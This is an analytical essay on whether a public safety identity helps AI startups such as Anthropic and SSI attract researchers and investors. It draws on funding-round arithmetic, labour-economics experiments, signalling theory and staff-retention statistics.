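# Safety identity as a fundraising and recruiting asset for AI startups

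## What is a safety identity, and what can it bring an AI startup?

The founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and both companies say they exist to develop AI safely. They have little else in common. Anthropic sells its Claude models to businesses and the public, and raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SSI had raised $7 billion by late August 2026 and had just over 50 staff, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and outsiders still knew almost nothing about its work.

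A safety identity is a company's public presentation of itself as founded for, and guided by, the safe development of AI. This is separate from whether the company is safe and whether people believe it is. Even if they do, that belief may not help it recruit or raise money. A lab could be careful without anyone noticing, or it could be widely trusted but attract staff and funding for another reason, such as a famous founder or fast-growing sales.

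### The parts of a safety identity

Most safety identities begin with a founding story. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. The founders say they all believed that more computing power alone would not give AI models good values. SSI's story begins with a dispute at OpenAI, where Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, nearly ousted the chief executive, Sam Altman. Globes traces the dispute to Sutskever's wish to slow development and keep the models safe. Outsiders can check who left and when, but the accounts of why come from people who now run competing companies.

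The mission statement is the easiest part of a safety identity to produce. Willison (2026) published the wording from the certificates of incorporation that Anthropic filed in Delaware. In 2021 the company committed to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced that phrase with humanity's long-term benefit. SSI describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Anyone can confirm that the companies wrote these words, but a careless company could write them just as easily, so economists would call them cheap talk.

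Legal form should bind a company more tightly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic says it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its chosen purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to explain the difference. Elon Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, whatever they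 thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

The directors largely decide how much weight those considerations get. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come when that benefit starts to cost money. Anthropic shares this legal form with OpenAI, as well as with the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is rarer. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. An outsider can read all of this in public filings, but the directors weigh the considerations in the boardroom, and, as Willison points out, a public benefit corporation does not have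 to send the tax authorities the yearly public documents that a non-profit does.

It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a company follows its published policies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic ties the safeguards it says it will apply to the capabilities of its models. Readers can compare versions of the policy and notice when the company loosens a promise, but they have to rely mostly on Anthropic to learn whether it applied a particular safeguard before a particular release.

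Published research is easier to examine, because other scientists can check it for errors and sometimes repeat the work. Here the two companies differ most. SSI went two years without releasing any research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, and for much of that time its website held little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. A large investor can ask to see more than the public does, as part of the checks known as due diligence. NVIDIA (2026), the chipmaker, announced that it had invested in SSI after "rare access" to the company's closely guarded research. NVIDIA did not disclose what it saw, so everyone else has to take both SSI's research and NVIDIA's judgement of it on trust. Even when a company publishes good safety papers, they don't prove that the models it sells are safe.

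The people a startup employs can also contribute to its safety identity. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and its best-known practitioners take their reputations with them when they change employers. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead such work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024. Gwern's *‘Anthropic’ directory* reproduces the message in which he wrote that he was "excited to join Anthropic to continue the Superalignment mission". Leike's move is public, but how much say a researcher like him has over what the company releases is much harder to see from outside.

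The most expensive part of a safety identity is giving up revenue to show restraint. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anyone can inspect the orders and rulings, which makes the dispute stronger evidence than a mission statement. But it is evidence about only two uses of the technology, and a company can set firm limits on weapons while rushing its safety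 tests. Other restraint may leave no public record. If a lab quietly delays a model, outsiders have only its word that caution was the reason.

### Rounds, valuations and shares

A startup usually raises money in rounds. In each round it creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. That price, multiplied by the number of all the company's shares, gives the valuation: the worth of the whole company implied by what investors paid for a part of it. A "post-money" valuation counts the new cash as part of the company. The fraction that the new investors receive is then

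share sold = money raised ÷ post-money valuation.

A startup that raises $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $5 billion sells 20% of the company, and its founders and other earlier owners keep 80%. If the post-money valuation were $2.5 billion, raising the same amount would leave them with 60%.

The $5 billion case closely matches SSI's first big round. In September 2024, SSI raised $1 billion when it was three months old and had 10 staff and no product, according to Peers in *What SSI’s $5 Billion Valuation Really Means*. In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to 机器之心. If both valuations were post-money, SSI sold 6.25% of the company in the second round, and owners who held 80% after the first round held 75% after the second. If the first round had been at the lower valuation, they would have held about 56%.

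If a safety identity's only effect was to double the price of that first round, the existing owners would have kept 20 percentage points more of the company. The advantage is hard to quantify, mainly because nobody can observe the round SSI would have raised under a different name and mission.

The same arithmetic applies to employees because startups pay them partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which they normally earn over several years. A researcher who owns 0.02% of a company worth $5 billion has a stake worth $1 million on paper. After a second round on the terms just described, the researcher's share falls slightly to 0.01875%, but the company is worth $32 billion and the stake is worth $6 million. The stake can also become worthless. Such an employee invests years of work, where a fund invests cash, and usually has far fewer other holdings to fall back on.

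Staff at a private company can normally sell their shares only to a buyer the company allows, or after it lists on a stock market. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that going public would let Anthropic's staff sell the equity they had earned, and Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Owning shares complicates the use of staff's praise as evidence of a lab's safety work. A researcher may join a lab out of sincere worry about AI, but once there also grows richer as the company's share price rises.

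### How the identity could turn into staff and money

A safety identity helps a startup most directly in recruiting. A researcher who worries about dangerous AI may choose a lab that shares the worry over one that pays better, or may be willing to build frontier models only at such a lab. A commentator whom White quotes in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* described the offer unkindly, saying that Anthropic sells researchers the creation of a "machine god", along with "the mantle of being the sort of person who cares about the dangers". The same commentator thought OpenAI had lost a great deal of talent to Anthropic in this way. This is an opinion about motives, with no count of departures to support it, but it suggests that much of the attraction may be the work itself, and that the safety identity may help mainly by removing an objection to doing it.

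A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to follow its staff's values, because it wants to keep their talent and loyalty. If so, a safety identity restrains the company as well as helping it, since people who joined for the mission can also leave over it. But the pressure described is only to "appear" to follow those values, so it restrains the company's conduct only to the extent that staff can tell whether the company actually follows them.

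Some funders care about AI risk for its own sake and may invest earlier, or at a higher price, than investors who look only at returns. Others may have no interest in safety but still pay more because they expect a safety identity to bring in researchers or customers.

A safety identity may help a startup win customers such as banks and hospitals, which want models that do not invent figures or leak records. Buyers who cannot test for reliability or catastrophic risk may take a reputation for preventing catastrophes as a sign of reliability, though the two are very different. A safety identity can also deter customers. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, Nolan reported.

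Finally, staff attract investors. A fund that cannot judge a research plan can still see who has agreed to work on it. The startup can then spend the fund's money on computing power, which researchers need for their experiments, and this makes the next hire easier. NVIDIA said that its partnership with SSI would increase the startup's computing power by an order of magnitude. Through this feedback loop, a small advantage in early hiring could grow into a large advantage in fundraising, whose origin would be very hard to trace.

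### The rival explanation

One could tell both companies' histories with almost no mention of safety. In that version, investors backed founders with exceptional records and, in Anthropic's case, a very fast-growing business.

SSI has attracted investors mainly through its founder's record. 卜, in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, credits Sutskever's reputation for the early money from large venture capital firms and for a valuation of about $30 billion. In Nvidia's announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, likewise praised Sutskever's breakthroughs "beginning with AlexNet", the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the present boom. His published remarks did not mention safety. 卜 also notes that Nvidia struck a similar deal in March 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, whose co-founder Mira Murati was once OpenAI's chief technology officer. A chipmaker has an obvious reason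 to tie famous founders to its hardware, whatever they promise about safety. Commercial growth cannot explain the investment, since SSI had no product and no revenue when Nvidia invested, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia just invested in a company that sells nothing*.

Anthropic's sales could explain much of its appeal to investors. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of Musk's lab xAI, "thanks largely to its early focus on enterprise customers". Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An investor with no opinion about AI risk could have bought shares on those numbers. A lab could also command a high valuation without Anthropic's reputation for caution. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) gave valuations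 of around $60 billion for Anthropic and about $51 billion for xAI.

The rival explanation is strong, but it overlaps with the one based on safety identity. If researchers joined Anthropic for its mission and then built models that businesses wanted, the identity contributed to those sales, and a comparison that sets sales aside will understate its effect. Sutskever's scientific reputation is also hard to separate from his credibility on safety, because both came from his career at OpenAI. The two explanations still predict different behaviour. If the identity matters in itself, some researchers should turn down better-paid offers for it and leave when the company breaks its promises, and some investors should pay more than they would for an equally eminent team without a safety mission.

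## Do workers and investors accept less money for a cause?

Many workers will turn down a better-paid offer in return for short hours, pleasant colleagues or work they believe in. They also demand extra pay for danger or night shifts. Labour economists have long studied these choices, and call the resulting difference in pay a compensating differential.

How much an employer can save this way depends on how many people it needs. For example, ten equally good researchers might be choosing between a lab with a safety mission and a rival without one. Three would give up $100,000 a year for the mission, three would give up $20,000, and four would give up nothing. A lab that needs three of them can pay each $100,000 less than the rival. If it pays everyone the same, it can pay only $20,000 less when it needs six, and it has to match the rival when it needs seven. A safety identity should therefore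 save a small lab more per employee than a large one. A large lab may pay as much as its rivals even though some of its staff would have accepted much less.

### A model of motivated workers

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) adds worker effort to the analysis. In its model, an employer hires a worker for a project that is more likely to succeed the harder the worker tries. The employer cannot observe effort, so it can only offer a bonus for success. A motivated worker also gets some satisfaction from success if the employer shares the worker's idea of the mission.

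Call the bonus b, the satisfaction θ and the value of success to the employer π. Let e stand for both effort and the probability of success, and suppose that effort costs the worker e²/2. Leaving aside the small fixed wage in the model, the worker chooses e to maximise

e(b + θ) − e²/2,

which gives e = b + θ. A dollar of satisfaction draws out as much effort as a dollar of bonus, and it costs the employer nothing. If the worker has no good alternative, the employer's best bonus is

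b = (π − θ)/2,

or zero if the worker cares about success more than the employer does.

Suppose a project's success is worth $700,000 to a lab and gives a researcher who shares the lab's mission satisfaction worth $200,000. The lab offers this researcher a bonus of $250,000, and the project has a 45% chance of success. The lab has to offer $350,000 to a researcher who cares only about money, and the chance of success falls to 35% because that researcher puts in less effort.

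AI researchers have good alternatives, so the lab must match what a rival would give them. If the rival's offer is worth u to the researcher, after allowing for the effort it takes, the bonus becomes √(2u) − θ. An outside offer worth $180,000 raises the motivated researcher's bonus to $400,000 and the other researcher's to $600,000. Competition makes the motivated researcher much more expensive, but the discount is still $200,000, the value of the satisfaction. High pay at a safety-minded lab therefore doesn't prove that its staff give up nothing. Testing that requires knowing what the same people could have earned elsewhere.

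Besley and Ghatak also argued that if an employer can change the mission after hiring, motivated workers who foresee this will be harder to recruit, and those already hired may lose their motivation. They saw this as a reason to have trustees who safeguard the mission and a leader who believes in it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles that remedy. In their model, donors who make their money conditional on a change of mission can also demotivate the staff and make the organisation less productive. Investors who press a lab to release its AI models faster could do the same.

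All of this depends on the model's assumption that workers can see exactly what kind of employer they are joining, which does not hold for AI labs.

### Experiments with job offers

Simple pay comparisons can hide a compensating differential, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same biologist at the end of postdoctoral training. Offers that allowed more science came with lower wages. The pattern held for jobs outside universities alone, but it depended critically on comparing each scientist's own offers. For the same reason, comparing average salaries at Anthropic and OpenAI would show little about how much researchers value the safety mission.

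Tastes also vary widely. *The Price of Silence* used a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists to estimate how much extra pay they would want to take an industrial job that restricted publishing. Some would have accepted the restriction for no extra pay. Those who saw papers as a way to advance knowledge wanted more than those who saw them mainly as a way to advance their careers. More able and better-trained scientists also wanted more. If AI researchers are similar, a secretive lab such as SSI would probably have to pay extra to hire the people who most want to share safety research, unless it offered them something else they value.

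Unlike those two studies, *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested a social mission, using experiments in two online labour markets. In the first, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do tasks that take a few minutes. Workers stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. Burbano then drew the payment at random and gave the task only to those who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Of the 434 workers in the final sample, the 342 who had first read about the company's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, against 15.8 cents among the rest. This 11% difference was only marginally significant. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect performance ratings. Without the message, they wanted about 7 cents more than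 the others, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Some of the 79 bidders read that the company wanted to provide an excellent service and to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among those who had not seen the message. That difference is probably too high because a few very large bids inflated it. The gap shrank from $58 to $33 when Burbano dropped the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between bidders. The promise of excellent service may also have had its own effect on the bids.

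The Elance message described only what the company hoped to do and committed it to nothing, but bidders still asked for less money. Altruism may not have been the reason. In the first experiment, workers who took the charitable programme as a sign that the employer would treat them well tended to ask for less. Burbano found only a correlation, but it suggests that a safety identity might attract people with no strong views on AI risk, who infer that a company worried about humanity will treat its staff well.

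A mission may help an employer more by attracting applicants than by reducing pay. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a data-entry firm and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They emailed job details to 1,103 people who had expressed interest, randomly offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half of the emails included four extra sentences explaining that the firm served charitable clients at cost because it wanted to help them make the world a better place.

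| Hourly wage | Applied after the neutral email | Applied after the email with the social message |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Overall, the four-sentence message raised applications by 24%, about three-quarters of the 32% increase from a large pay rise of $4 an hour.

The firm then hired 170 people and tracked their work for ten days. Hedblom and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the social message's effect on who was recruited from the effect of reminders at work. They estimated that the message attracted people who took 15% less time per item and were about 4% more accurate. High pay and the message also worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. A frontier lab could benefit in the same way if its mission attracted better applicants at the going rate, even if no researcher took a pay cut.

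It is less certain that a mission makes people behave better once they join. When Hedblom and colleagues reminded workers that the day's client was a charity, the workers spent 42.5% less paid time idle between tasks. But in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni employed more than 3,000 people and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the employer introduced a social cause. Their further tests pointed to "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to behave worse. By analogy, a researcher who feels virtuous about joining a safety-minded lab might scrutinize its releases less. But none of these experiments involved AI researchers or tested that kind of choice.

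### Investors who accept lower returns

For investors, the equivalent of a pay cut is a lower expected return. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) looked for lower returns in venture capital funds, which pool investors' money and put it into young companies. The data covered about 3,500 investors and 4,659 funds between 1995 and 2014. Of the funds, 159 were impact funds, which stated a social or environmental aim alongside profit. The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than comparable funds.

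Investors might not have expected such poor results. Barber and colleagues therefore estimated each fund's expected return using only what investors could have known when it was raising money. They then examined which funds each investor chose from those available that year. The choices implied that investors knowingly accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower in exchange for the social aim.

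Accepting an annual return a few percentage points lower can make a large difference to a startup's valuation. Suppose an investor expects a stake to be worth $40 million in ten years. If the investor requires a return of 15% a year, the stake is worth $9.9 million today. An investor who will accept 12% can pay $12.9 million, or 30% more. If such investors could supply the whole round, the startup could raise the same money at a 30% higher valuation.

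Only some kinds of investor were willing to make this sacrifice. Development organisations and foundations gave up 3.4 to 6.2 points, and investors under political or regulatory pressure gave up 2.3 to 3.3. Those subject to laws against investing for non-financial reasons gave up less. Investors appeared to give up most for funds that aimed to help the environment, the poor, or women and minorities. There was no reliable sign that they gave up anything for funds focused on small businesses, health or education, though the samples for each cause were small. Barber and colleagues suggested that people pay more for a benefit they regard as a public good than for one that could be profitable. AI safety could fall into either group, since it can mean preventing a catastrophe, which is a public good, or building a model that makes fewer mistakes, which is a better product.

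People can be willing to pay for a cause without caring much how well a company serves it. *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022) offered 527 experienced private investors a choice between two funds with the same past returns and risk, one of which also reduced carbon dioxide emissions. A €1,000 investment in that fund saved half a ton for some investors and five tons for others. The study measured how much more each investor would pay in fees for the greener fund. To encourage honest answers, the researchers made real investments for ten randomly chosen participants based on what they had answered.

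The investors would pay extra for the greener fund, but not significantly more for a saving of five tons than for half a ton. They had noticed the number, since 95% could recall it exactly afterwards, and those offered the larger saving agreed more strongly that the fund made a relevant contribution. When the researchers varied the funds' financial performance instead, willingness to pay responded strongly. A separate group of 125 wealthy, dedicated impact investors was just as insensitive to the size of the saving. The version published in 2023 kept these findings and attributed willingness to pay mainly to emotion rather than calculation.

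Investors in the experiment received reliable figures, so it did not test whether they check claims. But the results suggest they might not bother, because someone who would pay the same for a small benefit as for one ten times larger has little reason to find out which is on offer.

Investors gave impact slightly more weight when they could compare funds. When they saw two green funds side by side, they would pay 28% more for the one that saved ten times as much. But when the researchers cut both funds' savings by a factor of ten, willingness to pay barely changed. Investors were paying more for the better fund, however little either one saved. If people judge AI labs in this way, a lab may only need to look safer than its competitors.

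However, Heeb and colleagues discuss two experiments in which people did pay more for larger benefits. In both, the benefit was a donation to charity, which participants could compare directly with what it cost them. Such a comparison is much harder with AI safety, because no lab can reliably estimate how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

### Telling sincere companies from insincere ones

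In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers know which employers share their mission. The economist Michael Spence's 1970s theory of signalling covers the case where they do not. In Spence's main example, education, employers cannot see directly how able an applicant is, but if able people find studying easier, a degree can distinguish them even if it teaches them nothing useful.

For a company that claims to be sincere, the condition is

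cost to a sincere company ≤ gain from a reputation for sincerity < cost to an insincere company.

Outsiders learn nothing from an act that costs both kinds of company the same, however high the cost, because either both will find it worthwhile or neither will.

Suppose two labs look identical from outside, but one wants to develop AI safely and the other only wants the reputation. A reputation for safety is worth $300 million to either lab, through easier hiring and a higher share price. Each could publish a mission statement, which costs $10,000 in lawyers' fees, or delay a new model by three months for more testing, which costs $400 million in lost profit. Apart from any gain in reputation, the sincere lab would pay $250 million for the extra testing and the insincere lab would pay nothing.

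| | Sincere lab | Insincere lab |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a reputation for safety | $300 million | $300 million |
| Cost of a mission statement | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Result if the statement earns the reputation** | **about +$300 million** | **about +$300 million** |
| Profit lost through a delay | $400 million | $400 million |
| Value placed on the extra testing | $250 million | $0 |
| **Result if the delay earns the reputation** | **+$150 million** | **−$100 million** |

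Both labs will publish the statement, so it cannot tell them apart. Only the sincere lab will delay.

With these figures, the delay distinguishes the sincere lab from the insincere one only if it costs more than $300 million and no more than $550 million in lost profit. If the loss is smaller, the insincere lab will delay too, and if it is larger, the sincere lab will not delay. If a reputation for safety becomes worth $500 million, the insincere lab gains $100 million by delaying, so the same three-month delay no longer distinguishes the two. The more that recruits and investors will pay for a safety identity, the more profit a lab has to give up to show that it is sincere.

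Outsiders also need to know how much the lab lost by delaying. A lab whose model is not ready loses very little by announcing that it is waiting for safety reasons. SSI could not have sent this signal while it had no product, because it had no sales to postpone.

The calculation also assumes that recruits and investors will withhold the $300 million from a lab that offers only a statement. Burbano's freelancers lowered their bids after reading a few sentences about a company's goals, and Heeb and colleagues' investors paid about as much to save half a ton of CO2 as to save five. If people who join or fund AI labs behave the same way, an insincere lab can get the $300 million for the cost of a lawyer's letter. A sincere lab might still delay its model, but it would have no financial reason to.

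### Why AI labs may be different

In the job experiments, Burbano's workers gave up a cent or two on one site and some tens of dollars on the other, and there is no good reason to apply the same percentages to a frontier lab's offer worth millions. The effect could be smaller because more money is at stake. It could also be larger, because someone who will be rich either way has less use for another million and can better afford to act on a conviction. A researcher choosing where to spend several years also has more reason to investigate an employer's sincerity than a worker has to investigate a client offering $100.

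Equity makes it hard to tell whether a researcher has given up anything. Suppose the researcher described earlier, whose stake in a startup rose from $1 million to $6 million after one funding round, had turned down a rival offering $300,000 a year more in salary. Over four years, the researcher would lose $1.2 million in pay but gain $5 million on paper. Whether the choice was a sacrifice depends on how much the researcher expected the shares to be worth when signing, which outsiders rarely know. Retention rates, such as the high one often cited for Anthropic, are hard to interpret for the same reason, because staff may stay for a mission or for shares they have not yet earned.

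The experiments also attached a good cause to harmless work, such as entering data or labelling pictures, whereas some researchers object to building frontier models. If a safety identity mainly removes that objection, the relevant sum is the extra pay that a lab without such an identity would have to offer. For some researchers, no sum would be enough. None of these experiments measured how much extra pay would be needed to overcome such an objection.

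Impact funds offered investors a social benefit at the expense of returns, whereas many who bought into Anthropic or SSI presumably hoped to make a great deal of money. An investor who buys for profit and also likes the mission has given up nothing. A few wealthy people who worry about AI could fill a startup's first round and accept a high price for the sake of the cause, but they could not supply the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed. Those shares had to be priced to attract people who wanted only a return. If a safety identity raises a lab's valuation because investors care about the cause, the effect should therefore be largest in the earliest rounds.

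## Does its safety identity explain why researchers join and stay at Anthropic?

Most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. Former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the seven founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders neglected safety and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Anthropic's safety identity therefore very likely played some part in recruiting this early group.

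Other things drew them together too. Some of the people Nolan interviewed mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Altman. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* that Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence that the dispute was about safety, but also slights, power struggles and a bad relationship between Amodei and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. The early circle was also close. Dario and Daniela Amodei had once shared a house with Daniela's fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, whose philanthropy promoted effective altruism, according to To Vima, a Greek newspaper. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 could therefore have done so because they believed in its cause or because they wanted to keep working with a boss or friend.

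### Leike and the later recruits

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is the best single piece of evidence that Anthropic's safety identity attracts researchers. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. The team lasted less than a year and never received the resources OpenAI had promised it, according to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). Leike resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and took an almost identical job at Anthropic. Lazzaro argued that because the work hardly changed, a lab's commitment to safety might be becoming an important factor in hiring.

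That seems right for Leike, but he may have cared less about Anthropic's public image than about whether it would pay for his research. Sutskever left OpenAI in the same month after the same experience, but started his own company instead.

It is harder to explain by safety why the best-known recruits of 2026 joined Anthropic. They include Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, who joined in May, and John Jumper, who joined in June after sharing a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, also lists a co-founder of xAI, the head of Microsoft's AI platform, a Stanford economist and a former head of data-centre construction at Meta. These people did not become known for alignment research. A few may still have chosen Anthropic for its caution, but we can't tell that from a list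 of recruits.

Jumper left Google for Anthropic that June, within a day of Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini models, leaving for OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In explaining the recent departures to Nolan, five current and former DeepMind staff mentioned large cash offers, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to list, but not safety.

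### The values interview

Anthropic tries to select people who care about its mission. Candidates for every role have a culture interview with a specially chosen employee. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that one applicant had to say how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the share price fell to zero. Other candidates remembered a milder question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced.

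A candidate can say anything about a hypothetical stock crash, so the answer is weak evidence of their motives. Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews, which the founder of one coaching firm thought made sense for a job that could raise someone's salary by $200,000. One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had admitted to the interviewer they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and thought the answer was badly received. An interview like this may screen out people who are frank about money as well as those who care only about money.

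Anthropic does not negotiate pay, according to Mills's source. If so, it cannot pay its most committed recruits less than equally senior colleagues, so their commitment can save it money only if it sets its whole pay scale lower.

*What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), written by the investment firm SignalFire with Nick Lewis, one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting, called the mission the company's strongest attraction. It reported that 88% of people offered technical jobs accepted, as did 95% of those offered jobs in sales and related work. But Anthropic makes offers only to people who have passed the culture interview, so many who would have refused never received one. Salespeople also accepted more often than engineers, which is odd if fear of dangerous AI is the main attraction, though engineers probably had more rival offers.

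In 2026 Dario Amodei warned staff that more and more people were joining Anthropic for money rather than the mission, 新智元 reported. His warning deserves more weight than the recruiters' praise because a chief executive has little to gain from exaggerating that problem.

### Meta's offers

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, tried to hire leading AI researchers with enormous pay packages. Amodei said on a podcast that several Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He thought Meta was trying to buy something that can't be bought, "alignment with the mission". He refused to match the offers because he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague whom Zuckerberg happened not to pick. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) also notes that at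 least two Anthropic engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, had reportedly accepted Meta's offers.

If researchers gave up millions of dollars to stay, that would be far better evidence than an answer in an interview. Amodei did not say how many people had offers, what the offers were worth or what those people already earned. Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had gone to Meta. If both men were right, researchers also turned Meta down at a company without Anthropic's safety identity, perhaps because they thought Meta's models were poor.

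Staying may also have paid well. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September, when Anthropic (2025) announced its next funding round. Shares worth $5 million in March would have been worth about $15 million six months later, before allowing for dilution. People who leave a startup normally keep the shares they have already earned, so accepting Meta's offer would have meant giving up only the unearned ones. Even so, an employee who expected the share price to triple could have refused Meta out of self-interest.

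### How long people stay

Commentators most often quote figures from SignalFire (2025), which measured how many of each company's recruits were still there after two years. It also compared how many engineers moved to Anthropic with how many moved the other way.

| Company | Still there after two years | Engineers moving to Anthropic for each one moving from it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | – |
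| Google DeepMind | 78% | almost 11 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 8 |
| Meta | 64% | no figure |

SignalFire took the retention rates from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update. The rates cover all kinds of staff, and Meta's is for the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. According to Jackson, the Anthropic group consists of people hired between 2021 and early 2023.

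SignalFire is a venture capital firm, and its reports advertise the database it uses to help startups recruit. A stake in Anthropic would give it a further reason to praise the company. Anthropic is not among the five companies SignalFire lists as "notable investments", but SignalFire could still hold a stake, since the list is so short. SignalFire was not one of the three firms that led Anthropic's September 2025 round.

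The two-point lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much. If Anthropic had hired 200 people in the period, four more departures would have erased it. The 13-point lead over OpenAI would amount to 26 people, which is harder to attribute to chance or outdated profiles.

The flows between labs, which look more dramatic, depend on the labs' sizes. If one lab has 3,000 engineers, another has 500, and 2% of each group moves to the other lab in a year, 60 engineers leave the larger lab for the smaller one and 10 move the other way. That is a ratio of six to one, even though engineers at both labs were equally likely to move. SignalFire did not mention adjusting for size, though it accepted that some imbalance was natural between a fashionable startup and a larger, older lab.

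In its own explanation of Anthropic's lead, SignalFire credited autonomy, flexible working, clear career paths and engineers' liking for Claude, and did not mention safety. Two months later, it made the mission the main explanation in the article it wrote with Anthropic's recruiter.

### More recent figures

SignalFire (2026) reported that the frontier labs were coming to resemble big technology companies, with similar proportions of staff in sales, marketing and design, but it published no new retention rates for individual labs. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, has published a newer comparison. Nolan reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

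Fast growth inflates this ratio. If a lab of 1,000 people loses 100 in a year and grows by 20%, it must hire 300, or 3 for each departure. If it loses the same 100 but grows by 150%, it must hire 1,600, or 16 for each departure. In general,

hires per departure = 1 + growth rate ÷ departure rate,

where both rates are shares of the staff at the start of the year.

Zeki estimated that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. At those rates, the formula gives yearly departures of about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic but kept its own departure rate, it would have hired about 8 people for each one who left, still far fewer than Anthropic's 22. So growth does not explain most of the gap. The calculation is rough because it combines a ratio for one year with growth averaged over several.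 People also seldom leave in their first few months, which makes the lab with the most new staff look better at keeping people.

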